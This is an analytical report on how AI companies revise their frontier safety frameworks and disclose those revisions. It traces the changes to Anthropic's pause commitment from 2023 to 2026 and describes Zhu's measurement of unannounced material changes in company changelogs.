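The company could instead have written, "We have refined our testing schedule to focus on what matters most." That sentence would not be false, but it would leave out that the filter may now go three months without a test. "We now test the filter after every change" would be more specific but still misleading, because it mentions only the improvement. Zhu counts a commitment that becomes both stronger and weaker as weakened, so a small improvement cannot hide a loss. A company can avoid misleading readers by stating both what it strengthened and what it weakened.

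Because the company gave its figures, a customer can use evidence, not just opinion, to dispute the decision to stop testing monthly. Eight tests are not many, and attackers can discover new methods while the filter stays the same. A customer worried about this could ask the company to keep the monthly tests, or to test again whenever someone reports a new attack.

The last two fields matter most when something goes wrong. If the filter fails on 20 September, the date of effect shows that the monthly rule still applied. If it fails in November, seven weeks after its last test, the company has followed its rule, and the approver's name shows who accepted the longer gap. Real changelogs seldom contain this information. Meta's framework requires its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk to confirm an update. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed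 changes and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Neither company's changelog records who approved a particular change or whether anyone objected.

### Can a log be too complete?

A company that records every change can make the important ones harder to find. For example, *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) is a log by ConductAtlas, a commercial monitoring service. Its entry for 22 July 2026 records that a news link on the web page with Meta's framework had changed from one about a Canadian data centre to one about parental supervision tools. ConductAtlas rated the change as low in importance, but a reader looking for important changes still has to skip over it. A company that wanted to hide a weaker commitment could place it among a hundred such entries. Zhu acknowledges a similar danger with redlines, which can mark every edit without pointing out the material ones.

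Length is a problem even without trivial entries. Zhu counted 81 material changes in Meta's 2026 revision. At 120 words each, complete entries would take almost 10,000 words, and few people would read them.

However, the usual alternative is a short list chosen by the company, which has an interest in what it leaves out. OpenAI's twelve items were easy to read, but they did not mention the weaker commitment on external access. A better solution is to publish the same revision at three levels of detail:

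- a summary of one page, beginning with the commitments that the company has weakened or removed
- a complete entry for each material change to an existing commitment
- a redline of the whole document, which is the only place where spelling corrections and new links need to appear

New commitments could share an entry if they belong to the same new section. Of Meta's 81 changes, 57 were additions, so only 24 would need their own entries. At the same length, those 24 entries would total fewer than 3,000 words.

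The company would still decide which changes are material, and it might judge some wrongly. Anthropic believed that its April clarifications left the substance of its policy intact, but Zhu found four weakened commitments in the same revision. The redline made it possible to check Anthropic's judgment. Software can now do much of that checking, and Zhu used Claude models for the first comparison of 710 commitments across twelve revisions. But the software needs both versions of the text, and it cannot supply a reason that the company never published.

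## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

A changelog covers one revision at a time, so readers have to compare versions to see how much a commitment has changed over several years. This section follows Anthropic's promise to stop work when safety falls behind, because Anthropic has the longest public record. The company rewrote the promise in October 2024 and February 2026, and added a sentence to it in April 2026.

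| Version | Operative words | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever Anthropic's ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels"; "pause training" | When a model needs level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately |
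| 2.2, May 2025 | The same | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | When Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, plus "would strongly consider pausing" (added in April) | The added words cover all other cases |

The 2024 and 2025 versions both contain the promise to act promptly and the promise to pause training. The summary at the front of version 2.2 includes only the first, and the pause comes much later in the document. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that Anthropic would no longer stop a training run.

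### The promise of 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in a model's capabilities, whether it came from more computing power or better algorithms. The company therefore could not avoid a pause by improving its algorithms instead of adding computing power. It expected its level 3 rules on security and release to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

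Anthropic also would not excuse a model's risks because competitors' models were just as dangerous. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would measure those risks against a world without other companies' advanced AI. According to Williams and Freund, the first policy made only one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, where AI could help stop it.

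Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, that it was adopting its policy "unilaterally", and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Readers in 2023 had good grounds to believe that Anthropic would pause even if nobody else did.

### Interim measures and a wider exception

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced version 2.0 as "more flexible and nuanced". The company wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the new text, Anthropic explained what it would do if a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready:

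1. It would use faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network.
2. If such measures could not reduce the risk enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, for a security problem, delete the weights.
3. Until level 3 security was in place, it would not train any model that was equally or more capable. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would pause the training.

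Deleting a model is more drastic than pausing work on it, so version 2.0 was not simply weaker than version 1.0. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to delete a model.

The more important change was a footnote in which Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, posing a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, much the same argument it had rejected a year earlier. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

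The changelog lists eleven changes for October 2024 but omits this one. The announcement correctly said that the promise to pause remained, but the promise now depended much more on what competitors did.

In 2025, Anthropic did not change the wording of the pause clause, but the clause became less useful. In March, the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups and that the rule would add unnecessary complexity. In May, it activated its level 3 safeguards. The detailed pause clause covered only cases where those safeguards were missing, so there were few cases left where it would apply.

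A pause at the next level, level 4, would have depended on the policy's general promise and on standards that Anthropic had not yet written. However, the company promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

### When version 3.0 requires a delay

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automated research.

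In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is about to have one can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

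The table compares these rules with version 2.2 for a case in which a model needs safeguards that Anthropic does not have and no interim measure would be good enough.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a similar model | Anthropic must wait for the safeguards | It must delay, but only if the model is highly capable |
| All competitors with similar models have strong safety measures | It must wait for the safeguards | It must delay until it matches them, but only if the model is highly capable |
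| A close competitor has weak safeguards | It may lower its own requirements, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | It does not have to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell how good its competitors' safeguards are | It must wait for the safeguards | It does not have to delay |

The last row may matter most, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether either of its two situations applies. Doubt about competitors was a reason to wait under the old policy, but the new one lets Anthropic continue despite it. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal, writing that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

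The restriction to highly capable models also leaves a gap. A model might be able to help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but not be able to automate AI research. The new policy would not require Anthropic to delay that model, even if the company were two years ahead of everyone else. Anthropic would only have to extend protections at least as strong as its level 3 safeguards to more kinds of use.

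In April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases beyond the two already listed, and described this as mostly a clarification. The addition does not commit Anthropic to pausing in those other cases, since it could strongly consider a pause and then decide against it.

### The reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic did not use the word "pause" in its announcement of version 3.0. In the changelog, it called the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to the announcement. The company does explain in the policy's introduction why it no longer promises to reduce risk regardless of what others do. Karnofsky was much more direct in his personal account of the rewrite, describing the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause as the biggest change.

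Anthropic gave three main reasons in the announcement. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

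This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone else to act, but a weaker reason to think that the old rule could not work. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic did this when it activated its level 3 safeguards. At the next level, however, the same requirement could have forced the company to stop for a long time on inconclusive evidence.

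Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. In 2023, the company expected that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. Instead, it wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety discussions had made little progress at the US federal level. Karnofsky gives this less weight. He considers the lack of regulation nothing new and describes the rewrite mainly as a way to correct design flaws.

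Anthropic's third reason was that it might find the highest safeguards impossible to implement alone. As an example, it cited RAND's judgement that security level 5 (SL5), which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". This is weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic's most demanding recommendation to the industry calls for only about level 4.

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the security requirements by then could have meant a pause lasting years.

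Karnofsky also believes that the old rule put pressure on Anthropic's staff when they assessed its models. If the company concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would hurt it badly. So staff had a strong incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He felt this pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

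This is probably the best argument for the change, although any rule with serious consequences creates the same problem. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had passed a threshold. The new policy also keeps some of the pressure, because concluding that a model is highly capable can still lead to a delay or external review.

### The dispute over dropping the pause

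Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. The first was to keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do research at the forefront of AI safety. The second was to keep the promise but use the exception for reckless competitors, which would have encouraged Anthropic to claim that its own models added little risk. The third, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and add other measures.

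Despite their approval, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer breaks a well-known promise. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. They worry less about this than other critics do because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap. Six weeks later, Meta weakened its own rules on stopping, although nothing in its changelog connects the two decisions.

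Some of the disagreement is about what Anthropic originally promised. Karnofsky writes that the policy always contained language about revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR had suggested such an exception in 2023, but Anthropic's first policy had only the narrow emergency exception, and Anthropic added the broad one in October 2024. Critics are therefore right that the 2023 promise was unilateral, though Karnofsky is right that it was conditional well before 2026. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not.

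The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. They say more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

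The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably signed for different reasons. Their signatures show that Anthropic's explanation in February had not settled the matter, but the number of signatures does not measure how many people object to the loss of the pause in particular.

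### Does the power to revise make a promise empty?

Critics have a strong case, given the history of the pause commitment. Anthropic deliberately rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which it expected the old rule to become very burdensome. If a company can drop a promise as soon as it foresees the burden of keeping it, the promise gives people the least protection when they most need it.

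The promise did have an effect while it lasted, as the level 3 filters show. The policy was also hard to change. Karnofsky began arguing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it adopted. Even a promise that a company can revise makes backing out slower and more embarrassing, and how much slower depends on the rules for revision.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to get its board's approval for any change and to publish the new text before it took effect, but set no minimum notice period. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day it took effect, so outsiders had no real opportunity to object first. Version 3.0 explicitly allows Anthropic to publish changes on the day they take effect.

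In January, the invented company with the biology filter might have a model that it may not release until its theft protection is ready in March. If the board can change the rule immediately, it can drop the requirement and release the model the same week. With a three-month notice period for every weaker rule, the change would take effect in April, when the theft protection is already running. The board could still revise the framework, but not to escape a rule that had just become inconvenient.

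With a notice period, the company would have to keep following a rule for another three months even if it turned out to be harmful, for example because it diverted security staff from a more urgent problem. Karnofsky's warning about rigid commitments applies here. Exempting changes that an independent reviewer considers safer would solve much of this problem.

### Do published reasons make up for weaker terms?

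The new policy may be better than the old one when a close competitor has weak safeguards. Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements in that case, so Anthropic gave up little there, and version 3.0 requires it to explain itself in more detail. If the company considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

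In the other situations, an explanation is a poor substitute for the old rule. If no competitor was close and Anthropic could therefore safely wait, that rule would have kept a dangerous new model off the market until the safeguards were ready. A Risk Report would only explain why Anthropic had decided to release the model. Readers who found the reasoning weak would have no power under the policy to stop the release.

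Williams and Freund doubt that even a very worrying report would provoke the reaction that a pause would. Karnofsky, by contrast, expects that in the current political climate, a company that paused on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. Nobody has tested either prediction. Published reasons are most valuable when somebody can act on them, such as a board that must give approval or a customer who can choose another supplier. Williams and Freund suggest adding such a check by requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

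### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its old pause commitment, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) notes that Amodei had called in September for a slowdown in AI development.

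Amodei said that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making models behave as intended) than it had at the time, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay did not affect the models customers already use.

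The delay is evidence against the view that a company without a binding rule will never slow down. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. The delay is compatible with his prediction, since the policy did not clearly require it, but it also supports his claim that flexibility can leave room for caution.

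It is harder to tell how much caution to expect next time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, most of the benefit has to come from the safety work Anthropic does in the meantime. The six-week delay is also weak evidence of whether the company would accept a six-month one, which is closer to what the old commitment might have required.

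The delay weakens one part of Anthropic's case for version 3.0. In February, the company argued that if a responsible developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In November, it judged that it could wait at least six weeks without an agreement that others would do the same. It could therefore promise short delays in advance, for example to hold back training for up to six weeks if a new model's security was not ready. Such a promise would be much weaker than the one from 2023, but Anthropic has already shown that it can withstand a delay of that length.

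The announcement also differs from the old rule in how the delay ends. Under version 2.2, a pause in training would have lasted until Anthropic had implemented the required security standard and established that it was sufficient. Amodei's passage gives a minimum length and a restart month, but no standard that Anthropic must meet first. Outsiders can check whether training begins in January, but to judge whether the six weeks achieved their purpose, they would also need to know what standard Anthropic set and how close the company was to meeting it in November.

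## Measuring how much of a revision goes unannounced

Few customers or regulators will trace every promise they care about through several versions of a policy, as the last section did for Anthropic's pause commitment, so the completeness of a company's own account of each revision matters. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. The researchers warned that without a changelog or stated reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them. An incomplete changelog causes the same problem, and readers may not notice that anything is missing.

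Since 2024, the nonprofit The Midas Project has monitored sixteen companies' policy documents for unannounced edits, which it logs in its Watchtower. In early 2025, it noticed that Anthropic had deleted several voluntary commitments from its website, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic had made these commitments in 2023 at the Biden administration's suggestion, and they included pledges to share information on managing AI risks and research on bias. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). The deletion may therefore have changed nothing in practice, but later visitors to the page would not have learned that the commitments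 had existed.

Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, that the Watchtower also covers violations of safety policies. A log of cases can prove that unannounced edits happen, but measuring how common they are requires counting the announced changes too.

Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, measured the silent revision rate in September 2026 and revised the measurement in November. The rate is the share of material changes that a company's own account of a revision does not identify.

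### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected 43 files containing the frameworks of twelve companies, including the nine that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Zhu also used nine related documents, such as Anthropic's Roadmap, to help determine whether a commitment removed from a framework had been dropped or moved to another document.

Zhu compared the old and new texts in full for twelve of the 19 revisions. Eight of these had a changelog or a prose account, and the other four were xAI's, which had no account. Zhu gave Anthropic's five redlined revisions a rate of zero without comparing the texts in full. Zhu also did not fully compare the texts for Anthropic's March 2025 revision or Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision, though both came with an account.

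For each of the twelve, Zhu listed every commitment in the old version, looked for its counterpart in the new one, and then searched the new version for commitments that had no predecessor. This produced 710 "commitment instances". A commitment that went through two revisions counts twice. Each instance has one of six outcomes:

- **retained**, with no material change
- **strengthened**
- **weakened**, which includes commitments that became both stronger and weaker
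- **removed**
- **relocated**, meaning that the commitment survives only in another document or in a non-binding section of recommendations
- **added**

A change is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions. The invented company's framework might contain this passage:

> Every month, an outside firm will test the biology filter on all our public models. We will publish the score. If it falls below 95 per cent, we will take the model offline.

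The table gives a material change on each dimension.

| Dimension | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "all our public models" | "our most capable public model" |
| Threshold or trigger | "below 95 per cent" | "below 90 per cent" |
| Actor | "an outside firm" | "our safeguards team" |
| Strength of obligation | "will test" | "aims to test" |
| Disclosure | "publish the score" | "give the score to the AI Office" |
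| Consequence | "take the model offline" | "review the filter" |

Zhu applies a separate rule to lists. If a company says that it tests for dangerous abilities "including" hacking and later deletes hacking, Zhu counts the deletion as material because the list defined what the company would test. The same deletion would not count as material if the list began with "for example".

Zhu then classified each material change by how much a reader would learn about it from the company's account of the revision alone. Suppose the invented company lowers the minimum score from 95 to 90 per cent. The change is *announced* if the changelog contains a line such as "We have lowered the minimum score for the biology filter". It is *partially announced* if the company writes "We have revised our rules for testing the filter", because readers then know where to look for the change but not what it was. It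 is *silent* if the changelog does not mention the subject.

A company can also announce a whole class of changes at once if it states their direction. Only the company's own publications count. Karnofsky's essay is the frankest explanation of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but he wrote it in a personal capacity, so it does not improve Anthropic's score.

### The two rates

Zhu calculates the rate in two ways, which differ in how they treat partial announcements:

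strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 0.67. The lenient rate, which does not, is 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31. A reader of the announcement would have learned the direction of about a third of the changes.

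| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to April 2025 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
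| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

The best account in the table, Google DeepMind's six-item list for version 3.1, fully announced only about half of the changes. The totals exclude xAI, which has no rate because it published no account of its changes. Its four revisions contained 88 material changes. If all of them counted as silent, the strict rate for the twelve revisions would be 71 per cent and the lenient rate 43 per cent. A regulator using this measure would do well to publish both sets of totals, so that a company cannot improve the industry's figures by explaining nothing.

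The rates also depend on what counts as one commitment. The invented passage about the biology filter could be one commitment or three: to test, to publish and to act on a low score. Suppose the company weakened all three parts and announced only the new testing schedule. The strict rate would be 67 per cent if the passage counts as three commitments, because two of the three changes went unannounced, but a generous reader who counts it as one could call the change announced and get a rate of 0.

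To test how much this matters, Zhu repeated the calculation with whole sections of the frameworks, which gave 170 units instead of 392. The strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. These figures understate how much goes unannounced, since a section counts as announced if the company announced a single change in it. When Zhu instead counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58 per cent. The safest conclusion is that company accounts omit or obscure roughly half to two-thirds of what changes.

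Neither rate weights changes by importance. A new rule on when a company must stop training counts the same as a longer interval between reviews, so a company with a low rate could still have left its most important change unannounced.

### Who did the coding

A Claude model did the first round of coding, following a fixed rulebook. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 instances individually and checked a sample of 45 of the others, changing one. Three fresh runs of the same model later produced different codes for 249 instances in total. Zhu re-examined all 249, had new runs of the model code them again without access to the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements.

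These later steps changed 125 of the codes for how a company had announced a change, 84 of them from silent to partially announced. Both codes count towards the strict rate, so it fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent overall, and from 50 to 15 per cent for Anthropic's 2024 revision. The lenient rate is therefore much more sensitive to a second reading of the same documents.

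Zhu measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two coders disagree on 24 per cent of cases when they would disagree on 60 per cent by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.60 = 0.60. Two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of fifty instances. Their alpha with the final codes was above 0.9 on whether a change was material and on its outcome. On whether the company had announced the change, it was 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almost all these disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced".

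For the sample, the strict rates were 52 and 55 per cent under the two models' codes and 58 per cent under Zhu's. The size of the problem therefore depends somewhat on the coder, but the problem appears under all three sets of codes.

A more serious weakness is that no human coded the documents independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rulebook and settled the disputes. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu's results show no obvious favouritism, since 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments in Anthropic's version 3.0 count as weakened, removed or relocated. Still, models from one family may share blind spots, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than agreement with a person would be. Zhu has released the fifty-instance sample and its instructions, and a few independent readers could code it quickly.

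One of Zhu's decisions about Anthropic shows how much judgement the coding involves. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. Zhu first coded the removal as partially announced and later as announced, because Anthropic had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader would be unlikely to guess from that phrase that the promise had gone, so the final code seems too generous.

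The other decision seems somewhat harsh. For the 2024 revision, Zhu matched the original pause commitment to the new promise to reduce interim risk and coded the commitment as silently weakened. It did become narrower, but version 2.0 still contained a promise to pause training.

### Whether the form of the account matters

Itemised changelogs did only a little better than narratives, with a strict rate of 61 per cent compared with 70. The difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to choose which three of the eight accounts to call narratives, 13 per cent produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Before the re-examination, the gap was 11 points and looked more convincing. Zhu now treats the difference as not established.

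Long accounts are not much more informative than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and still had a strict rate of 67 per cent. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items matters more than length. Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), and the correlation with the number of words was weaker (−0.24).

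This is weak evidence, since a correlation across eight revisions is very imprecise and the link almost disappears once the number of items is divided by the number of changes (−0.13). Zhu contrasts Microsoft, which published six items for 21 changes and had a rate of 86 per cent, with OpenAI, which published twelve for 42 and had a rate of 57 per cent. But both companies published two items for every seven changes, so the number of items cannot explain OpenAI's lower rate. The content of each item probably matters more.

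Redlines score zero by definition because they show every edit. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. Readers of the company's two prose accounts would have missed two of those changes, or learned only that something had changed without learning what.

However, Anthropic did not state the direction of those two changes anywhere. A changelog entry that names a change without its direction counts as only a partial announcement. Under the same standard, the redlined revision would have a strict rate of 40 per cent instead of zero. Readers can often work out the direction by comparing the old and new wording, but the announced category is meant for changes where they don't have to.

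### Weaker commitments and stronger ones

*Silent Revision* claims that companies are less likely to announce changes that weaken a commitment than changes that strengthen one. Zhu counts removed and relocated commitments as weakened. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70 per cent), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 per cent). Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions that had an account.

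On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, with 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings silent, a difference well within the range of chance. But companies described weakenings less clearly. They mentioned the subject without giving the direction or substance of the change for 37 per cent of weakenings and 22 per cent of strengthenings. The finding therefore depends on the line between announced and partially announced, where the coders disagreed most.

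The pattern also depends heavily on particular companies. Google DeepMind fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions. Without those revisions, the strict rates would be 65 per cent for weakenings and 59 per cent for strengthenings. Without Anthropic's 2024 revision, the gap would be wider, at 78 and 50 per cent. Some comparisons within a single revision also involve very few changes. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and three other revisions contained four strengthenings each. The pattern deserves further study, but it isn't strong enough to support an accusation against companies in general.

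Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. This result changes little under different ways of counting. Leaving out any one company gives a figure between 67 and 78 per cent, and leaving out commitments that became both stronger and weaker gives 70 per cent.

The three-quarters figure for weakenings leaves out 173 new commitments. With these included, weakenings make up 48 per cent of all material changes. The number of additions is not a reliable measure of improvement, because a new statement that a company "may" do something counts as an addition. Meta alone accounts for 57 additions, and Naver's count is too high because only a summary of its 2024 framework exists in English. Most changes to existing commitments weakened them, but companies also added many new ones, and a count can't show whether the additions make up for the weakening.

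### Changes to governance, and changes since SB 53

These accounts are particularly unhelpful to readers who want to know who makes safety decisions. On the strict reading, 78 per cent of governance changes were silent, the highest figure among the nine categories of commitment. The lowest was 46 per cent, for changes to which dangers a company tests for. In one silent governance change, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function".

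With only 67 governance changes to examine, the true share of silent changes could be anywhere from 66 to 86 per cent. That range overlaps with the one for testing methods, where 72 per cent of changes were silent. On the lenient reading, the governance share falls to 36 per cent, slightly below the shares for testing methods and third-party involvement. Zhu draws no conclusions from the differences between categories.

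California's duty to justify material changes does not seem to have made companies' accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five after it. One of the five, Anthropic's version 3.0, revises a voluntary policy and so falls outside the legal duty, but the rate for the other four is also 67 per cent.

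The later group also leaves out four Anthropic revisions from 2026 that came with redlines. If those four contained about 27 material changes in total and all counted as announced, the rates before and after the law would be equal. Version 3.1 alone contained five. There are too few revisions to conclude that the law made matters worse or that it had no effect. Still, a duty to give reasons has not been enough to produce complete lists of changes.

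### Why companies leave changes out

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, specialists each see only their own part of the work, so nobody sees the whole. If this happens at AI companies, the people who write a changelog describe the changes they intended and miss others that colleagues made under the same heading. The many partial announcements fit this explanation well. For example, a company that writes "we have revised our security standards" describes its project accurately without listing its effects.

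Vaughan's explanation gives no reason why companies would say less about changes that weaken their policies. To explain this, Zhu uses theories by John Meyer and Brian Rowan and by Nils Brunsson, in which organisations display rules that outsiders approve of but work differently in practice. Such an organisation would advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu does not infer intent, noting that changelog writers may simply be proud of new measures.

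The evidence for this second explanation is thin, because it relies on the fragile difference between weakenings and strengthenings. If companies wanted to look good, we would also expect them to announce their new commitments, but on the strict reading 62 per cent of these went unannounced. Inattention and a preference for short summaries could explain much of the record instead.

### A duty to list every change

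Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change to a commitment and whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code clearly requires such a list.

In its legal framework's changelog entry for 8 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The entry gives the reason for the change but not whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach. Readers could not compare the texts to find out, because Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework. Without the changelog, they might have learned little about the revision. A rule requiring companies to list changes would therefore also need to require them to keep old versions available.

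Zhu writes that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty "mechanically", but this conflicts with the requirement to state the direction of each change. The law could resolve this by requiring both a list and a redline. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a similar record for a short list of goals. A framework with dozens of changes would take more work, but staff could record the changes as they draft them.

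One objection is that the proposed duty would burden companies with precise frameworks most. A company that promises only to "manage risks appropriately" will rarely have anything to list. SB 53 already gives companies a reason to be vague, and the new duty would strengthen that reason unless the law also set minimum standards for what a framework must contain.

Others object that the law should leave companies room to adapt. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for this reason that SB 53's lack of detailed prescriptions is arguably a strength. That is a good argument against setting the contents of frameworks by statute, but a weak one against requiring companies to list changes, because they could still revise their frameworks as often as they liked. Frequent revision even makes a list more useful, since readers have more versions to keep up with.

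Stelling and colleagues raise a different difficulty. A company may strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public text, and a list would then record a weaker commitment even though the company had become more careful. The company could explain this in its stated reason for the change, but customers could no longer hold it to the old wording.

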